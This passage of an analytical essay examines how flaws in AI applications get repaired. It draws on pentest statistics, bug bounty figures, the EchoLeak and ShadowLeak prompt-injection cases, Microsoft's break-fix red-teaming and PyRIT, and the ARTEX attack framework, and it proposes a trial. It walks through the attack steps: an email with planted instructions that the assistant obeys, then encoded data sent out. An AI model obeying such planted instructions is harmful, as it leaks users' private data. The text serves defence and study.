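Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low repair rate largely to problems inside models, which a customer's security staff often can't fix. He gives this explanation in *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, a press release for the 2026 edition. The airline's planted note fits this explanation, since the airline can't retrain the model.

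Cobalt's findings weaken the excuse that companies depend on a model's developer for repairs. The most common flaw in its 2024 AI tests was SQL injection, at 19.4% of findings, and stored cross-site scripting made up 9.7%. Both are old website flaws that a company can repair without the developer's help. Prompt injection accounted for 11.5%. These shares cover findings of every severity, so the serious flaws may still be mostly in the models. To find out, Cobalt would have to publish a separate repair rate for each kind of flaw.

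A customer can also limit the damage from a flaw it can't fix. In one of Cobalt's cases, testers used prompt injection to make a financial company's fraud detection system reveal personal data and details of its database. The fix included giving the model access only to the data fields it needed and restricting what it could output. These changes may not have made the model any harder to fool, but they reduced the data it could reveal. Ollmann likewise advises companies to block a vulnerable model's access to data instead of waiting for its developer to fix it.

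Repair statistics can be unreliable in such cases. If the airline limits refunds to the original card, one tester might mark the planted-note failure as fixed, while another might leave it open because the model still obeys the note.

Companies knowingly leave some flaws unfixed. Cobalt describes security teams that join a project late and face pressure to approve the launch, much like the testers in China whom Ren and colleagues interviewed. It says many companies accept a flaw if they don't expect it to cause a major breach, a regulatory penalty or serious damage to their reputation. That can be reasonable when a chatbot is occasionally rude, but it is less so when an airline's passengers would bear the loss and never learn that the airline knew about the flaw.

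### What bounty totals leave out

Bug bounty totals are little guide to whether reported flaws get fixed. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). That is about $7,900 per report. The number of researchers rose by 63% from the year before, while payments rose by about 18%.

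The totals suggest that more people will look for flaws if a company pays them and widens the list of eligible targets, as Microsoft did. AI also contributed to a sharp rise in reports in the second half of the year. But the figures cover all of Microsoft's eligible products and don't separate flaws in AI applications from the rest. Eligible reports are those Microsoft considered worth paying for, so counting them doesn't show how soon it repaired the flaws or whether the repairs lasted.

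The finder and the company can also fall out over how a report is handled. A researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse published attacks on unpatched flaws outside the usual disclosure process, alleging that Microsoft had mishandled reports and withheld payments. Publication gave attackers a chance to use the flaws before Microsoft's customers had a fix, whoever was right about the payments. If the airline starts a bounty program, it will need enough engineers to answer the reports as well as money for the rewards.

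### EchoLeak, from report to repair

EchoLeak is a well-documented flaw in an AI application that went through most of these steps. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal data from a company by sending it an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack down into four parts:

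1. The attacker sends an email that contains instructions for the assistant.
2. Copilot retrieves the email along with other company content, which it has permission to read.
3. The model obeys the instructions and collects data from beyond that email.
4. The application sends out a request with the data encoded in it, and the attacker can observe the request.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a paper about the case, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. This means the attack worked without the victim having to click on anything. Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers.

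No single part of the attack is alarming by itself. An assistant that searches email has to read messages from strangers, and many applications load images or links from the internet. A test of the model alone could have shown that it follows planted instructions, but not that Copilot would then let the data out.

Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. A company that repairs critical flaws first would have prioritized EchoLeak under Microsoft's score but not under the database's.

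Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install an update. The airline's application is also hosted, so every passenger is protected as soon as the airline's engineers add the ownership check to the refund tool. When customers run software themselves, each one remains exposed until they install the developer's repair.

It is harder to say how much harm the repair prevented. If nobody had attacked a customer before the repair, the number of victims was already zero, and nobody can know how many there would have been without it. Some attacks are also hard to detect. A similar flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to a user's Gmail. A planted email could make the tool send private data to an attacker directly from the AI company's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*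 points out that such a theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or in the employer's monitoring. Only the company that runs the service may be able to check whether anybody used the attack.

### A repaired flaw comes back in another form

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in February 2024, before EchoLeak. As with EchoLeak, the attack began with an email from the attacker. Text planted in the email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. If the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

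By the following year, Aim Security had developed a similar attack on the same product that didn't require the user to click anything. Microsoft may have fully fixed the first flaw, but the model could still follow instructions in an email, and the application still had another way to send data out. A tester who only repeated the 2024 attack would have reported no problem.

Amazon had a similar problem with its business assistant, Amazon Q, and responded by no longer displaying links. Users lose the convenience of links, but the change stops every attack that relies on a link in the assistant's reply, however the attacker words the instructions. It wouldn't stop an attack that sends data out by another route.

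ShadowLeak took less time to repair than the 2024 Copilot flaw. The researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Both repairs took longer than the 30 days Anthropic now allows for serious flaws before it publishes them. Two cases are too few to establish a typical repair time, and researchers are more likely to write about flaws that companies eventually fix.

### Rounds of attack and repair

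Microsoft has also tried to make repairs last by repeating both the testing and the repairs. While developing its Phi-3 family of small language models, released in 2024, the company used what Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. Testers attacked a model, developers changed its training to address the failures, and the testers attacked again. The rounds covered many kinds of harm.

This is sensible engineering, but the paper doesn't give failure rates for each round, so readers can't tell how much any round helped or whether the later ones were worth doing. It also warns that a repair can introduce new risks, and suggests that attackers and defenders working together continually (known as purple teaming) may achieve more than a single round of attack and repair.

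Some of the benefit seems to have carried over to languages that the safety training didn't cover. Microsoft's testers later examined Phi-3.5 in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Its safety training had been only in English, yet its refusals and its resistance to jailbreaks transferred "surprisingly well" to the other three languages. All three have plenty of text for a model to learn from, so the result may not hold for languages with less, such as Tagalog.

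The product team fixed the outdated video software in two ways. It installed a secure version of FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved the component into an isolated environment with no access to network resources. If someone finds another flaw in FFmpeg, the isolation should limit what an attacker can do with it. The update alone would have stopped a replay of the original attack, so passing such a retest is a weak sign that a repair will last.

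Even an incomplete repair can prevent harm if it makes attacks unprofitable. Suppose a planted note produces a $400 refund in 2% of tries, and each try costs the thief $5 for a new account. He needs 50 tries on average, so he spends $250 to steal $400. If the airline cuts the success rate to 0.5%, he needs 200 tries and spends $1,000. A thief who does the arithmetic will give up, even though the flaw is still there. This won't deter an attacker who wants something other than money, such as a stalker looking for one person's travel plans.

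Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the path of buffer overflows, a type of memory error that caused many break-ins in the early 2000s. Programmers never eliminated buffer overflows, but layers of defense and safer designs made them much less of a problem. The comparison is encouraging, but programmers can define a buffer overflow exactly and write code that rules it out, and nobody can yet do the same for prompt injection, such as when a model follows instructions in an email.

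### When attackers have the tools too

A thief could use the same software as the airline's engineer to send 1,000 probes. Microsoft acknowledges this about PyRIT, its free testing tool. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that PyRIT can automatically jailbreak a target using versions of powerful models without safeguards, and they quote a comparison with a broom, which can sweep a floor or hit someone over the head. Microsoft released PyRIT anyway, hoping other organizations would use it to find flaws in their own systems.

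PyRIT may help defenders more than attackers. The airline can run it before launch, on a test copy, and see the refund tool's logs, while a thief can try it only on the live website and may lose his account. Attackers also need it less. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that jailbreaking most models still takes little effort, and that handwritten jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums. But the airline benefits only if it fixes what it finds, and a company that ignores testing tools gives an advantage to any attacker who uses them.

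A recent example from conventional cybersecurity shows the harm an open tool can do. ARTEX is a free framework whose AI agents break into a network when given a goal in ordinary language. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that the developer published ARTEX in July 2026 and intended it for authorized security tests. Criminals and other attackers were using it by August. The FBI links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, so a company with a half-life of even 10 days for fixing flaws may be far too slow.

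Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the developer said malicious actors had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and took it down. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available, and in early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Anyone who publishes attack software should assume they can't withdraw it.

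Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a broader account on November 24 in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency says attackers were using frameworks "originally designed for red teaming", by which it means the older kind of red-teaming, against computer networks. The six frameworks it names don't include PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo or RAMPART, which test AI models and applications. The most prominent of the six, ARTEX, scans servers, steals passwords and moves through a company's network.

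The NCSC's account is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a company publishes a tool for testing AI applications, but it is better evidence that repairs are urgent. The agency says that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The FBI's list of weaknesses that attackers exploited with ARTEX includes "insecure direct object references", the term for flaws like the airline's missing ownership check. An attacker might find that flaw with a conventional tool, without trying to fool the model.

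The rise in attacks also doesn't show how much difference ARTEX made, because the NCSC attributes it partly to cheap open models and people who illegally resell access to AI services. The FBI says the attackers mostly ran ARTEX with Chinese models that were cheap and had no visible guardrails when the request looked like a penetration test. If the developer had never published ARTEX, some attackers would presumably have used one of the other five frameworks.

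To learn whether publishing attack software does more harm than good, researchers would have to count attacks before and after publication and measure whether owners repaired their systems faster. They would also need to compare the results with those for similar flaws with no published attack. ARTEX is a single case with evidence only about attacks, because the warnings about it give the number of victims but not the number of companies that used it to find and fix a flaw.

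Repairs and attacks may also rise at different times. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC was describing such a rise. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that the agency had also warned companies to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. If discovery keeps getting easier and repair doesn't, more of the flaws that testers find will wait to be fixed.

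### The study that is missing

Webster's case for giving testing tools to every developer assumes that the tools will make their applications safer. None of the evidence above tests this by comparing developers who had such tools with similar developers who did not. Surveys can't settle the question either. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, one in five organizations said they had experienced a security incident involving a language model in the past year, but another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. Companies that test more may also notice more incidents.

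A randomized trial could answer the question. Researchers would recruit several hundred companies about to launch AI applications and randomly assign half to receive a testing tool and an engineer's help setting it up. The rest would carry on as usual. Since most of these tools are free, the researchers couldn't stop the second group from using one, but they could record who did. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second used a tool, and its effect was the same for every company, the average difference in outcomes between the groups would be only half that effect.

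The researchers would have to compare the groups as assigned, including companies that received the tool and never ran it. Leaving those out would repeat the problem in Dreadnode's study of automation, where the people who chose software were probably already more skilled. It would also make the result less useful, because a tool that busy developers abandon after a week doesn't protect anybody.

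An independent team would then attack every application without knowing which group it belonged to. The attacks would have to be new to both groups, because the companies with the tool might otherwise do well only from having practiced on the same prompts. The team would also send ordinary requests, to catch any application that had become safe by refusing those too.

This hidden test creates an ethical problem. Testers who find a serious flaw should tell the owner, but the owner may then repair it, and later incidents would reflect the researchers' help as well as the tool. One solution is to run the test at the end of the year, after counting the incidents, and report every flaw then.

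The researchers would count incidents the same way in both groups. They could install the same monitoring in each application, collect customers' complaints, and have reviewers decide what counted as an incident without knowing which group it came from. They would also record when each company found, reported and repaired each flaw, and replay the old attacks months later. If the tool doubled the number of findings but incidents stayed the same, these records would show which step had failed.

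The trial would have to be large. Suppose 20% of companies without the tool have a serious incident during the year, as the survey might suggest. The researchers would need about 200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 900 in each group to detect a fall to 15%. The hidden test could detect smaller differences with fewer companies because it measures flaws in every application rather than relying on rare incidents, but a difference in flaws wouldn't prove a difference in harm.

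A third group could receive the same amount of engineering help to tighten permissions and add approval steps, but no testing tool. An airline that can spare one engineer for a month has to choose whether she should use the testing tool or add these safeguards, and the trial would show which choice left fewer passengers with a missing refund.
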